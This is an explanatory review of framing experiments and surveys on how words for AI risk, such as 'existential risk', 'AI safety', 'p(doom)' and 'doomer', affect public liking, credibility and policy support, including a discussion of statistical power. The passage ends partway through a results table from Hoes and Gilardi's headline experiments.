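# How the Words Used for AI Risk Affect Credibility, Partisanship and Policy Support: Evidence from Experiments and Surveys

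## The words in dispute and how their effects are tested

Researchers, campaigners and company executives who warn that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous harm disagree about what to call that harm. Some speak of "extinction" or "existential risk", and others of "catastrophic risk". Some prefer the milder "AI safety", and many would rather discuss harms that already occur, such as biased hiring software and faked pornography. They disagree partly because they fear different things and partly over tactics. Those who favour blunt language argue that the public cannot respond to a danger that nobody names. Their critics reply that talk of doom makes the speaker seem irrational, turns the subject into a partisan dispute, or draws attention away from present problems. Experiments can test both sides' claims about how people respond to particular words.

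The best-known sentence in the dispute was published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and signed by leading AI scientists and chief executives. It begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and lists that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pollsters soon asked the public about it. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, the political scientists Hoes and Gilardi (2025) treat it as a prominent expression of the existential risk narrative, which they contrast with a narrative about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

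### Where the terms came from

The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined "existential risk" in *Existential Risks* (2002) as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He sorted risks by scope (personal, local or global) and intensity (endurable or terminal), and called a risk existential only if it was both global and terminal. A stolen car is a personal, endurable loss, while genocide is local and terminal. A conventional world war, though horrible, would count as global and endurable because humanity could eventually recover. A catastrophe could be existential without killing everyone if the survivors could never again develop. Bostrom's list of existential risks included "badly programmed superintelligence" alongside nuclear war and engineered viruses.

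"Global catastrophic risk" is a looser term that writers generally use for very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. Extinction is therefore one kind of existential risk, and existential risk is one kind of global catastrophic risk. A writer who replaces "existential" with "catastrophic" widens the claim. But a survey respondent who has never seen either definition probably notices only a change of tone, which is why experimenters can treat the swap as a change of name.

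"AI safety" is harder to define. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposed a field of "AI safety engineering" in 2011, when researchers in this area often studied how to keep a superintelligent machine in sealed hardware. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) traces how the phrase then spread. The influential 2016 research agenda "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" covered accidents in machine learning, such as harmful side effects, and treated protection against malicious people as a separate but related field. By 2025, the International AI Safety Report also included cyberattacks and disinformation under "safety".

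The older, catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" is still in use. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) distinguish a "Safety Conception", which includes any research aimed at reducing harm from AI, from a "Catastrophic Conception", which limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future systems. They find that the catastrophic meaning is as old as the phrase itself. Researchers often profess the broad meaning while working with the narrow one, and even the Wikipedia article on AI safety opens with a broad definition and then adds that the field is particularly concerned with existential risks. Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend the broad meaning, chiefly because the boundary of a field affects which experts lawmakers listen to. The ambiguity also makes polls harder to interpret, because people who say they support "AI safety" may be thinking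 of rogue machines or of faulty chatbots.

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) object more strongly to the narrow meaning. They argue that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who come to the subject from other directions, mislead the public about what the field does, and create resistance to safety measures among people who doubt the predictions of extinction. Their evidence is a review of 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, in which the largest group concerned noisy and unusual data. The review shows how varied the technical literature is, although its search included any machine-learning paper with a word beginning "robust" and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The claims about exclusion, confusion and resistance are predictions about how people react, which a literature review cannot test.

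The choice of word also marks which camp a researcher belongs to. The "safety" camp studies extreme risks and machines that deceive, while the "ethics" camp studies bias, accountability and present harms. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from twelve conferences and found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same camp. They attribute the split partly to what they call the distraction argument, that attention to speculative disasters takes money and talent away from people whom AI is harming now. The camps are perhaps less separate than the 83.1% figure suggests, since 51% of researchers with two or more papers had used both vocabularies, judging by the papers' keywords. Within the safety camp, Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first to warn that AI could kill everyone, stopped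 using the phrase "AI safety" because it had come to cover so much else.

"P(doom)" is shorthand for a person's estimated probability that AI will cause extinction or a similar disaster. The earliest known use seems to be a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI. In it the programmer Tim Tyler, a sceptic, asked why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently. The expression reached the newspapers in 2023. In *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King objects that it has no settled meaning, because it can refer to death within ten years or within two hundred, and to the chance of disaster overall or only on the condition that someone builds a superintelligence. For example, someone who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 50%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at 20%, can truthfully report a p(doom) of 20% or of 10%,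 so two people who report those different figures may not disagree.

The expression reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from the AI company Anthropic with a post that accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives and drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, then put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observed that inside a laboratory such a figure can express enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while hardly anyone outside would board an aircraft at those odds. This is a plausible explanation of why people react so differently to the same number, but it is a journalist's and isn't based on a survey of what readers took "10%" to mean.

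"Doomer" is a label for a person. It was rare until the mid-2000s, when people began using it for those who expected dwindling oil supplies to wreck the economy, and it then spread to pessimists of many kinds. In the AI debate it is usually dismissive. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites "doomer" and "accelerationist", the label for the opposite camp, as name-calling that shows the debate becoming tribal. Politicians have since used "doomer" too. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, warns that the word can turn a belief that is open to revision ("Given the evidence I have, I think disaster is likely") into an identity ("I am a doomer"), which creates a class of non-doomers and gives both sides a reason not to change their minds. Some people who dislike the word still use it because they know of no equally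 descriptive alternative.

### Changing the name, the content or the speaker

Comparing people who say "existential risk" with people who say "AI safety" can't isolate the effect of the words, because the two groups and their audiences also differ in education, politics and existing beliefs. Experimenters avoid this problem by randomly assigning each participant to read one version of a text. With enough participants, the resulting groups, which researchers call arms, are similar in age, party and prior opinion. If their answers then differ by more than chance would produce, researchers can attribute the difference to the text. A study that does this with different presentations of an issue is called a framing experiment.

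What the experiment shows depends on what differs between the texts. For example, a polling firm might want to know how to win support for a hypothetical bill that would make companies let outsiders test their most powerful AI systems before release.

The firm could run a name-only experiment, which changes only the term for the risk. Participants in both arms would read the same paragraph about the bill, except that it would refer to "existential risks from AI" in one arm and "catastrophic risks from AI" in the other.

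An experiment could instead change the content of the message. One group would read that AI might escape human control and kill everyone, and the other that AI is already turning down qualified job applicants. Both groups would consider the same bill, but with different information and different reasons to support it. Political scientists call this emphasis framing.

Alternatively, the firm could keep the wording the same and change the speaker, attributing the paragraph to a computer scientist for one group and to a Republican senator for the other. Naming the senator also gives participants a party cue, meaning information about which party supports a position, and some will answer based on that cue without weighing the argument.

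Researchers also study equivalence framing, in which two texts state the same fact in different but logically equivalent wording, such as a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of survival. Few disputes about AI vocabulary fit this definition, because the competing words, such as "doom" and "catastrophe", differ slightly in meaning.

Studies often vary more than one of these features at once. Field randomly assigned AI experts to read one of four passages, among them a summary of the case for concern by Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, and a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The passages differed in argument, tone and author, so a difference in reactions could not be attributed to any one of them. Hoes and Gilardi used tighter controls. They showed participants five news headlines with short lead texts, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks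 or its benefits, and had ChatGPT rewrite all of them in the style of one newspaper so that style would not vary with content. Their control group saw no headlines, so a gap between it and the existential-risk group could reflect either the warnings or simply having just read about AI. Comparing the headline groups with one another avoids this problem because all of them read about AI.

Public events isolate the effect of a word less well than experiments do. The alarm of September 2026 combined the word "extinction", a numerical probability and a speaker with inside knowledge of a leading company. It cannot show whether "extinction" is a good word to use, because no one could observe how people would have reacted to a gentler word under the same conditions.

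Each kind of change, if it works, calls for a different remedy. If the name affects people's views, advocates can easily substitute a better term. If the content does, they may have to argue from harms other than those they fear most, which raises a question of candour as well as tactics. If the speaker matters most, changing the terms will not help, and advocates will need to find other people to deliver the warning.

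### What counts as an effect

An experimenter must also choose what to measure afterwards. Participants can be asked whether they like a term, find it credible, believe the warning or support a policy. They can also be asked how important they think the issue is compared with others, which pollsters call its salience. Or the experimenter can observe what they do, such as whether they sign a petition or write to a representative.

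These outcomes do not necessarily move together. Someone may find "doom" distasteful but remember the warning for years. Someone else may fully believe the warning but conclude that nothing can be done, which gives them little reason to act. People who think extinction is nonsense could still support the testing bill because they are worried about their jobs. People may also express support in a survey but not spend an evening writing to a senator.

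Campaign consultants often measure only how appealing a message is. In a message test, they show people whole messages and ask which are most persuasive or motivating. In one common format, MaxDiff, participants pick the most and least compelling items from each of several small sets, and their choices are used to rank the items. In a dial test, participants rate a speech moment by moment as they hear it. These methods are good at finding the best of several options. But a ranking only compares messages with each other, so the top message of twelve may have changed no minds. People are also unreliable judges of what has persuaded them.

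Beliefs about an AI risk include both how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. In their first study, Hoes and Gilardi asked how likely people thought it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various problems, then realised that the question might mix up the two. Their second study asked about them separately. Headlines about existential risk appeared to make people rate immediate harms such as bias as more likely (up 0.36 on a ten-point scale) but less significant if they happened (down 0.42). Neither shift was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and neither appeared in the third study, so these results are not evidence that extinction headlines have this double effect. They do show how a message's measured effect can depend on the question asked, since a single question about "concern" might have shown a rise, a fall or no change. Hoes and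 Gilardi also sensibly recorded supporting a petition and signing it as separate outcomes.

### How to read a result

Suppose the polling firm puts 700 people in each arm and about half of each arm supports the bill. Even if the wording made no difference at all, the two percentages would rarely match exactly, because each arm is a different random draw of people. The standard error measures the typical size of such chance gaps:

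√(0.5 × 0.5 / 700 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 700) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points.

By convention, researchers call a difference statistically significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which is about 5.2 points here. When wording has no effect, chance produces a gap that large in only one experiment out of twenty. A true effect of exactly 5.2 points would reach significance only about half the time, since chance lowers the estimate as often as it raises it. Most researchers want 80% power, meaning an 80% probability of detecting an effect that exists. To achieve that, the true effect must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, or about 7.5 points. For answers on a rating scale, the natural unit is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their average. The smallest effect detectable with 80% power is then 2.8 × √(2/700) ≈ 0.15 standard deviations.

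The same arithmetic gives the limits for studies of other sizes.

| People per arm | Standard error (points) | Smallest effect reliably detected (points) | In standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 0.40 |
| 350 | 3.8 | 10.6 | 0.21 |
| 700 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 0.15 |
| 1,500 | 1.8 | 5.1 | 0.10 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 2.0 | 0.04 |

These limits are approximate. A study that asks each person's opinion before and after the message can detect somewhat smaller effects, while one that weights its sample heavily to match the population can detect only larger ones. Field had 111 experts spread over four passages, or fewer than 30 per passage. A simple comparison of two groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about three-quarters of a standard deviation.

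A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore only weak evidence that the wording has no effect. If the firm measures a gap of one point, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about four points to a gain of about six, so an advocate hoping for a gain of three points learns very little. An experiment of this size can also exaggerate an effect. If the true effect is two points, the experiment has only about a 12% chance of reaching significance, and any significant estimate must be at least 5.2 points, more than double the true effect. For this reason, small studies that report large effects from a single word deserve suspicion.

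Showing that a phrase "polarises" the public takes a much larger sample than showing that it lowers support, because the firm has to subtract one party's uncertain estimate from the other's. With 350 Democrats and 350 Republicans in each arm, it can estimate the effect of the wording within each party, but it can reliably detect a difference between those effects only if the difference is about 15 points or more.

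Testing many hypotheses makes false positives more likely. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them had been false, an average of three or four would still have appeared significant at the 5% level. They therefore corrected for the number of tests, which raised the p-value of one apparent effect from 0.03 to 0.37.

### What research on persuasion leads one to expect

Research on framing and campaign messages is much older than research on the vocabulary of AI risk, and it gives some idea of what effect sizes are realistic. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message, sender, or receiver* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 experiments on 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign, with 34,000 participants. On average, an advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, about a tenth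 of the smallest effect that an experiment with 700 people per arm can reliably detect. Presidential candidates are unusually familiar, whereas opinions about AI are newer and may change more easily, so effects of several points would not be surprising. But the advertisements were complete, professionally made appeals, and a name-only experiment changes just a word or two, which may make its effects smaller.

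Experiments also tend to overstate framing effects outside the laboratory, where people hear from both sides. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, gave participants one-sided or competing frames on issues such as whether a hate group should be able to hold a rally, which can be presented as a matter of free speech or of public safety. A strong frame moved opinion when people heard it on its own, but opposing frames of similar strength tended to cancel out. Opinion depended more on how strong people found an argument than on how often they heard it. An AI experiment in which participants read only a warning therefore estimates the effect of an unopposed warning, whereas a real audience will also hear the speaker called a doomer.

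The effects of wording also fade with time. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman presented competing messages over several weeks and found that most people gave disproportionate weight to the most recent one, because the influence of the earlier one had faded. Participants who thought hard about the first message held on to their opinions better. Most wording experiments measure opinions within minutes of participants reading the text, when the effect is near its peak.

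Neither experienced communicators nor general theories reliably predict which messages will persuade. In *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024) asked campaign professionals to forecast the results of experiments on 172 messages about 21 issues. The professionals did barely better than chance, and not meaningfully better than members of the public after adjustment for the public's tendency to overestimate the effects. In *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, Hewitt, Broockman, Coppock and colleagues (2024) analysed 146 experiments that American campaigns had run on 617 advertisements with more than 500,000 respondents. Some advertisements persuaded more than others, by margins small in absolute terms but large enough to matter to a campaign. The usual theories of what makes an advertisement persuasive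 were of limited use in predicting which ones would do better, and a feature that helped in one setting often failed to help in another.

Most advice about AI vocabulary is the kind of forecasting that Broockman, Kalla and colleagues found so unreliable. King describes their own case against "p(doom)" as complete speculation, informed by many arguments on Twitter. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh write that the existential framing "may" exclude and "could" mislead. They could well be right, and so could the advocates of speaking plainly about extinction, but a moderately large experiment is better evidence than an experienced communicator's intuition on either side.

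## Experiments that change only the name

Few published experiments have changed the name of a risk while keeping the rest of the message the same. The best are three pilot studies that Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published in November 2024. They came out of effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the best ways of helping others and that includes many people who work on AI risk. Its members have long argued over whether to present their concerns as "existential risk", as specific dangers such as AI and pandemics, or as "longtermism", the view that improving the distant future is a key moral priority. Before these studies, they had almost no data on the question.

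### "Existential" and "global catastrophic" risk

The most useful pilot tested nine names on about 2,100 American adults, who were randomly split into three groups. One group of 690 saw only the names, such as "existential risk reduction" and "effective altruism". Another 696 saw only a short description of each idea, and 710 saw both. Participants rated how much they liked or disliked each item on a seven-point scale.

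Two of the names, "existential risk reduction" and "global catastrophic risk reduction", had the same description: a field that tries to reduce the dangers of pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and new technologies "that place civilization at risk". In the group that saw names and descriptions together, each participant saw this description only once, under one of the two names chosen at random, so only the name differed.

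Participants in all three groups liked "global catastrophic risk reduction" relatively well. With only the name shown, it came just behind "effective giving" and "high impact giving", while "existential security" did relatively poorly and "longtermism" did worst. "Existential risk reduction" scored significantly higher than "longtermism", but Rethink Priorities did not single it out as doing well or badly.

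People liked almost everything more when they read a description than when they saw only a name. Most bare names scored well below the descriptions, except those that more or less explain themselves, such as "effective giving". The gap arose mainly because more people gave a neutral answer to bare names, and "existential risk reduction" probably means little to someone who has never heard of it. The instructions may also have contributed, since the researchers told only the people who saw bare names to judge by the name alone.

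None of this is a strong reason to drop the word "existential". The discussion of the results includes no direct test of "existential" against "global catastrophic", and in the part of the study best suited to one, at most about 355 people saw each name with the shared description. The true number may be nearer 240, because each person in that group saw only five items, with similar ones swapped for each other, and "existential security" may have been one of the alternatives. A comparison of groups that size would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 0.2 to 0.25 standard deviations, and a smaller penalty for "existential" could still matter to a campaign.

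Comparisons within the bare-name group are more precise because all 690 people rated every name. But seeing nine names together encourages people to compare them, while someone reading a news article normally sees only one. The researchers acknowledged this in the comments below their post and said that showing each person a single name would give a better estimate of its effect.

The results for giving suggest that a popular name may not help much once people know what it stands for. "Effective giving" and "high impact giving" also shared a description. Both did well when people saw only the names, but fell behind other items when people read that the movement wanted them to use evidence and reason to choose charities.

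An earlier, unpublished test by the same organisation seems to have produced a clearer ranking. The philosopher William MacAskill, a prominent advocate of longtermism, mentioned it in a 2022 comment on *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander preferred "existential risk" for talking to non-philosophers, because it conveys, without relying on a disputed moral theory, that they and everyone they know might die. MacAskill replied that "global catastrophic risk" and "long-term risk" had done "a fair amount better" than "existential risk" in the test. He gave no scores or sample size, and a commenter who looked for a write-up could not find one. Together the two tests are mild evidence that "global catastrophic risk" is the more appealing term. Neither shows that it makes anyone more worried about the risk or more willing to support a policy.

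A new name would probably not have improved the response to longtermism in the 2024 study, because people responded poorly even when they saw only its description, of a future "potentially hundreds or thousands of years away". Talking about grandchildren might have helped, but that changes the content as well as the name. According to MacAskill's comment, one of the three best-performing messages in the earlier tests was about securing a good future for our children's children and their children, which is close to longtermism without the label.

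### "Safe" AI and the threat of extinction

In another pilot, Rethink Priorities described eight causes to about 1,400 American adults without naming them. Each cause had a "moderate" and a "controversial" description, and about 700 people saw each version. The moderate description of work on AI was "Ensuring that advanced artificial intelligence is safe, through research and regulation." The controversial one was about preventing "possible threats from advanced artificial intelligence, which could threaten the extinction of humanity". Participants rated how much they would like or dislike a movement that promoted giving resources to the cause.

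Participants generally liked the controversial versions less. The researchers reported large gaps for factory farming and for the welfare of digital minds, and no apparent gap for climate change or pandemics. They did not put AI in either category, which suggests that the extinction version was at most moderately less popular.

The gap, whatever its size, can't be attributed to the word "extinction", because the two sentences differ in other ways. The moderate one describes a good outcome and names two familiar ways of getting there. The controversial one contains both "threats" and "threaten", and names no specific action. Someone might prefer the moderate version because they favour regulation, find extinction far-fetched, or like the more cheerful tone. To find out which, an experimenter would need intermediate versions, such as one that added "through research and regulation" to the sentence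 about extinction. The pilot is a case of emphasis framing, and the researchers say that only larger studies with more versions could show whether people were reacting to "extinction" or to something else, such as the message sounding too radical.

The pandemic result gives reason to doubt that talk of humanity's end always puts people off. The controversial description warned of disastrous pandemics, some of them man-made, that "could threaten the destruction of humanity". People liked it about as much as a description of strengthening health systems. The researchers suggest that Covid-19 had made such warnings sound less alarmist, though they also say the two descriptions may have been too similar. If the Covid explanation is right, warnings of extinction from AI could become more acceptable as people grow used to hearing about AI disasters. Repeating the experiment now, after the alarm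 of September 2026, could test this.

All eight causes tended to appeal most to Democrats and least to Republicans, but this does not show that the extinction wording made the parties disagree more.

### The popularity of "AI safety"

The third pilot asked about 1,200 British adults to rate several ideas, each presented with its name and a description. "AI safety" averaged 6.00 on the seven-point scale, "global catastrophic risk reduction" 5.95, "effective giving" 5.65 and "longtermism" 4.75. "Pandemic preparedness" was also in the top group. Rethink Priorities estimated that about 78% of people would rate AI safety above longtermism, 61% would rate it above effective giving, and 51% would rate it above global catastrophic risk reduction.

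"AI safety" received a high average score of 6.00, but nobody read the same description under another name, such as "AI security" or "preventing AI catastrophe", so the score may simply reflect approval of the goal. A commenter on Alexander's post had guessed that "AI safety" would meet more resistance than "AI alignment", a term for making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, because safety departments are rarely popular within organisations. The British public does not seem to share this dislike of "safety", but the study did not include "alignment", so the guess remains untested.

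People can like AI safety without treating it as urgent. In the earlier tests that MacAskill described, AI came last among about ten risks for which people thought the government should prepare. Those tests predate ChatGPT, so people may since have moved AI up the list. Still, they may approve of AI safety much as they approve of road safety, without thinking that it deserves more attention than other problems. The British participants most wanted to learn about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety. They were far less interested in learning about pandemic preparedness, though they liked it just as much.

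Before publishing, the researchers invited forecasts of six results on Manifold, a website where people bet on predictions with play money.

| Comparison | Participants | Market's favourite | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liking for "effective giving" or "AI safety" | British | Effective giving (72%) | AI safety |
| Liking for "effective altruism" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" | British | Effective altruism (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
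| Liking for "effective giving" or "pandemic preparedness" | British | Effective giving (62%) | Pandemic preparedness |
| Interest in "AI safety" or "pandemic preparedness" | British | Pandemic preparedness (67%) | AI safety |
| Liking for the term "existential security" or "global catastrophic risk reduction" | American | Global catastrophic risk reduction (67%) | Global catastrophic risk reduction |
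| Liking for the term "longtermism" or "existential risk reduction" | American | Existential risk reduction (70%) | Existential risk reduction |

Four of the six favourites lost. In three of those cases, traders had underestimated how much people would like work on catastrophes compared with charity or altruism in general. But six forecasts are too few to prove much. Even if the questions had been independent, which they were not, a market with accurate probabilities would get four or more of the six wrong about one time in ten. The researchers also chose the questions after seeing the data, so that each would have a statistically significant answer. Still, the failures are consistent with the poor forecasts of the campaign professionals whom Broockman, Kalla and colleagues studied.

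Rethink Priorities advises readers not to change their minds much based on these pilots. Different descriptions might have produced different rankings, and the samples were too small to detect anything but relatively large effects. What people say they like in the abstract may also be a poor predictor of whether they would join a movement or even sign up for its mailing list.

Much of the relevant evidence is also private, so the published studies may not be representative. On its funding page, *Testing responses to "effective altruism", "longtermism", "existential risk" etc*, the organisation's survey team says that private clients commissioned more than 80% of its projects, which have included tests of names for organisations. In later published work, the team found that messages containing "doing good better", a well-known slogan of effective altruism, consistently did worse than messages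 without it, and a second study replicated the result. So a short phrase can have a detectable effect that people who have used it for years may not notice. The team's next studies were likely to compare AI framings with those of effective altruism in general.

### Names for the technology

Researchers have also tested names for the technology itself. These experiments show how far a change of name can affect people's opinions about AI, but they can't show whether "existential" is a good word.

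*Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang and Dafoe, 2019), a June 2018 survey of 2,000 American adults, asked whether people agreed that a technology "requires careful management". The survey randomly varied whether the technology was AI, robots, or both.

| Wording | People | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 667 | 84.4% | 4.5% | 11.1% |
| "Robots" | 677 | 82.0% | 7.6% | 10.5% |
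| "AI and robots" | 656 | 81.5% | 5.4% | 13.1% |

Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant effect of the wording. The 2.4-point gap between "AI" and "robots" is compatible with anything from about two points lower agreement for "AI" to about six points higher. The statement was so mild that more than four in five people agreed with it under every wording, which left little room for a more alarming word to raise agreement. A proposal that divided people evenly would have been a more sensitive test.

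Participants wanted careful management of both AI and robots, but they did not think the two words meant the same thing. Elsewhere in the survey, Zhang and Dafoe asked one random group which of ten technologies used AI and another which used robotics. About 63% of the first group said virtual assistants such as Siri used AI, but only 45% of the second said they used robotics. For industrial robots, the figures were 40% and 68%.

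A later pair of experiments found a similar pattern with a longer list of names. In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021), Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues randomly assigned 397 people, most of them British, to one of ten terms for a system that makes or supports decisions. The terms included "artificial intelligence", "algorithm", "computer program" and "sophisticated statistical model". Participants read nothing else about the system.

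The choice of term strongly affected how participants imagined the system, accounting for 44% of the variation in how familiar it seemed and 11% in how complex it seemed. "Artificial intelligence" sounded more humanlike than most of the other terms, and less controllable than "computer" or "robot". Participants then judged whether the system would do better or worse than a human at thirteen tasks, such as predicting the weather and diagnosing mental illness. No term produced ratings significantly different from those for "artificial intelligence". The estimated differences were all within 0.14 points on a five-point scale, whereas the choice of task moved the ratings by as much as 1.8 points. With about 40 people per term, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 points or more, but the name clearly mattered much less than the task.

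In their other experiment, Langer and colleagues gave 622 people a short story about a workplace. In the story, a human manager or a system with one of six names either assigned maintenance work in a factory or evaluated a call-centre employee. People rated the decision as fairer when an "algorithm" or a "sophisticated statistical model" made it than when "artificial intelligence" did. They also trusted those two and the "robot" more than "artificial intelligence". The researchers found no effect of the name on a seven-question measure of procedural justice, which covered matters such as freedom from bias.

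The paper describes the effects on fairness and trust as overall effects, but they apply only to evaluating the employee, because its statistical model allows the effect of each name to vary by task. "Sophisticated statistical model" got the best ratings for evaluating the employee and the worst for assigning the maintenance work. This reversal suggests that the most trusted name depends on the task, but it needs replicating, because there were only about 44 people for each combination of name and task, too few to reliably detect anything but large differences.

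Critics of AI coverage also worry that describing software as if it were a person misleads the public. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They gave Americans seven or eight pages of articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems such as those used by Netflix. Half the packets used anthropomorphic language. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", and the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The versions differed in many phrases rather than one name, but the underlying information was the same.

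The 718 people who read these packets answered questions before and after reading about responsibility for harm, loss of human control, jobs, safety testing and AI's effect on society. Hou and colleagues then calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit the hypotheses that the language had an effect and that it had none. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there was no effect. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other. The language could still have a small effect, or one that builds up over years of reading it.

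Another 97 people read the researchers' "Doomsday" packet, which contained unedited excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. They included a warning that AI's capabilities "may soon rival the immense power of nuclear weapons". After reading the packet, people viewed AI's effect on society less positively and had less confidence in safety testing. The evidence for the first change was overwhelming, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, but the evidence on whether people became more worried about losing control of AI was inconclusive.

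Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the comparison is uneven because they compared the two styles between groups of readers, but compared the "Doomsday" readers only with their own earlier answers. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, so some of the apparent loss of confidence could have come from the new questions. Comparing these readers with the other groups, who answered the same questions, would have removed this problem. Despite its title, the packet tested the content of a warning, not the word "doom".

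### The missing test of "doomer"

Searches of research papers and the web in late 2026 found no experiment that randomly assigned people to read "doom", "doomer", "AI safety" or "AI security" in place of another term. The searches were not exhaustive, and a company or campaign may have run such a test in private. These are the words people argue about most, and governments have renamed AI safety institutes without any published test of how the public interprets the new name.

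*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, lists large-scale surveys of terminology as work that still needs doing, along with tests of whether people understand the distinctions once someone explains them. These would be useful, but a survey of what people think "AI security" means would not show whether the phrase wins their support. An experiment in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes closer to testing that, because it varies whether a proposed regulation is meant to strengthen people's safety or technological innovation. But those are different policies, and someone who prefers the first has not necessarily responded to the word "safety".

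No experiment seems to have varied the name of the risk and then asked whether people believed the warning or supported a law. Combining the existing experiments can't fill this gap, because Rethink Priorities varied the name of the risk but measured only liking and curiosity, while Zhang and Dafoe measured something closer to support for a policy but varied the name of the technology.

"Doomer" describes the speaker rather than the risk, so testing it would need a different kind of experiment from "existential risk". An experimenter could show everyone the same article quoting a scientist, and vary only whether the article introduces the scientist as an "AI doomer", an "AI safety researcher" or an "AI researcher". The experimenter could also vary who uses the word, because readers might discount "doomer" as an insult from an opponent but take it as an admission from the scientist.

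Replacing "AI safety" with "AI security" may change what people think the work involves. A good experiment would therefore ask participants what they thought the term covered as well as whether they supported the work. Otherwise, a rise in support for "AI security" could mean either that the new name made the same programme more appealing or that people thought they were supporting a programme against hackers. The experiment would also need about 4,400 people for each term to reliably detect a three-percentage-point difference in support.

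## Experiments that show people warnings of extinction

Researchers have tested warnings of extinction more often than names for the danger. In most studies of warnings, people read headlines, an article or an argument, then say how likely or serious they think the danger is. These studies test the content of a message and do not isolate the effect of the word "extinction".

### The distraction hypothesis

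The largest of these studies tested the complaint that warnings of extinction distract from the harms AI already causes. Many critics made this complaint in 2023, in the months after the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction. Meredith Whittaker, an advocate for AI ethics, spoke of a "fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" that was hijacking attention. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in software, said putting hypothetical harms first diverted money and lawmakers' attention. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, also feared that speculation would crowd out nearer problems.

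*Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects statements that talk of extinction distracts from AI's other harms, and notes that the people who made them rarely offered evidence. An essay in the magazine Noema at least explained how the distraction might happen, which is that people and institutions have limited attention and take cues from one another about where to direct it. Even if attention is limited, though, talk of extinction could draw it from subjects unrelated to AI, or could lead people to think about AI's other harms as well.

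*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) splits the complaint that talk of existential risk distracts people from present harms into two claims. Critics must show that such talk has some effect, such as more hype and investment in AI, and that this effect causes the distraction. Either claim could be false. For example, investment did grow, but the success of ChatGPT may have attracted it, and that investment may then have made people worry more about extinction.

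### What extinction headlines change

Hoes and Gilardi tested whether the warnings distract individual readers. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice. The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and the samples were balanced for ideology and gender.

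Participants read headlines about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, or no headlines, and then rated statements about what AI might do. The first experiment used only an ambiguous question about what AI would "cause or be capable of causing", which the paper calls "capability". The second replaced it with separate questions about "likelihood" in the next ten years and "impact", meaning how significant an outcome would be if it occurred. The third used all three measures.

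The table shows how reading the existential headlines changed people's ratings, with P-values corrected for the number of hypotheses.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.005 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.005 |
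| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

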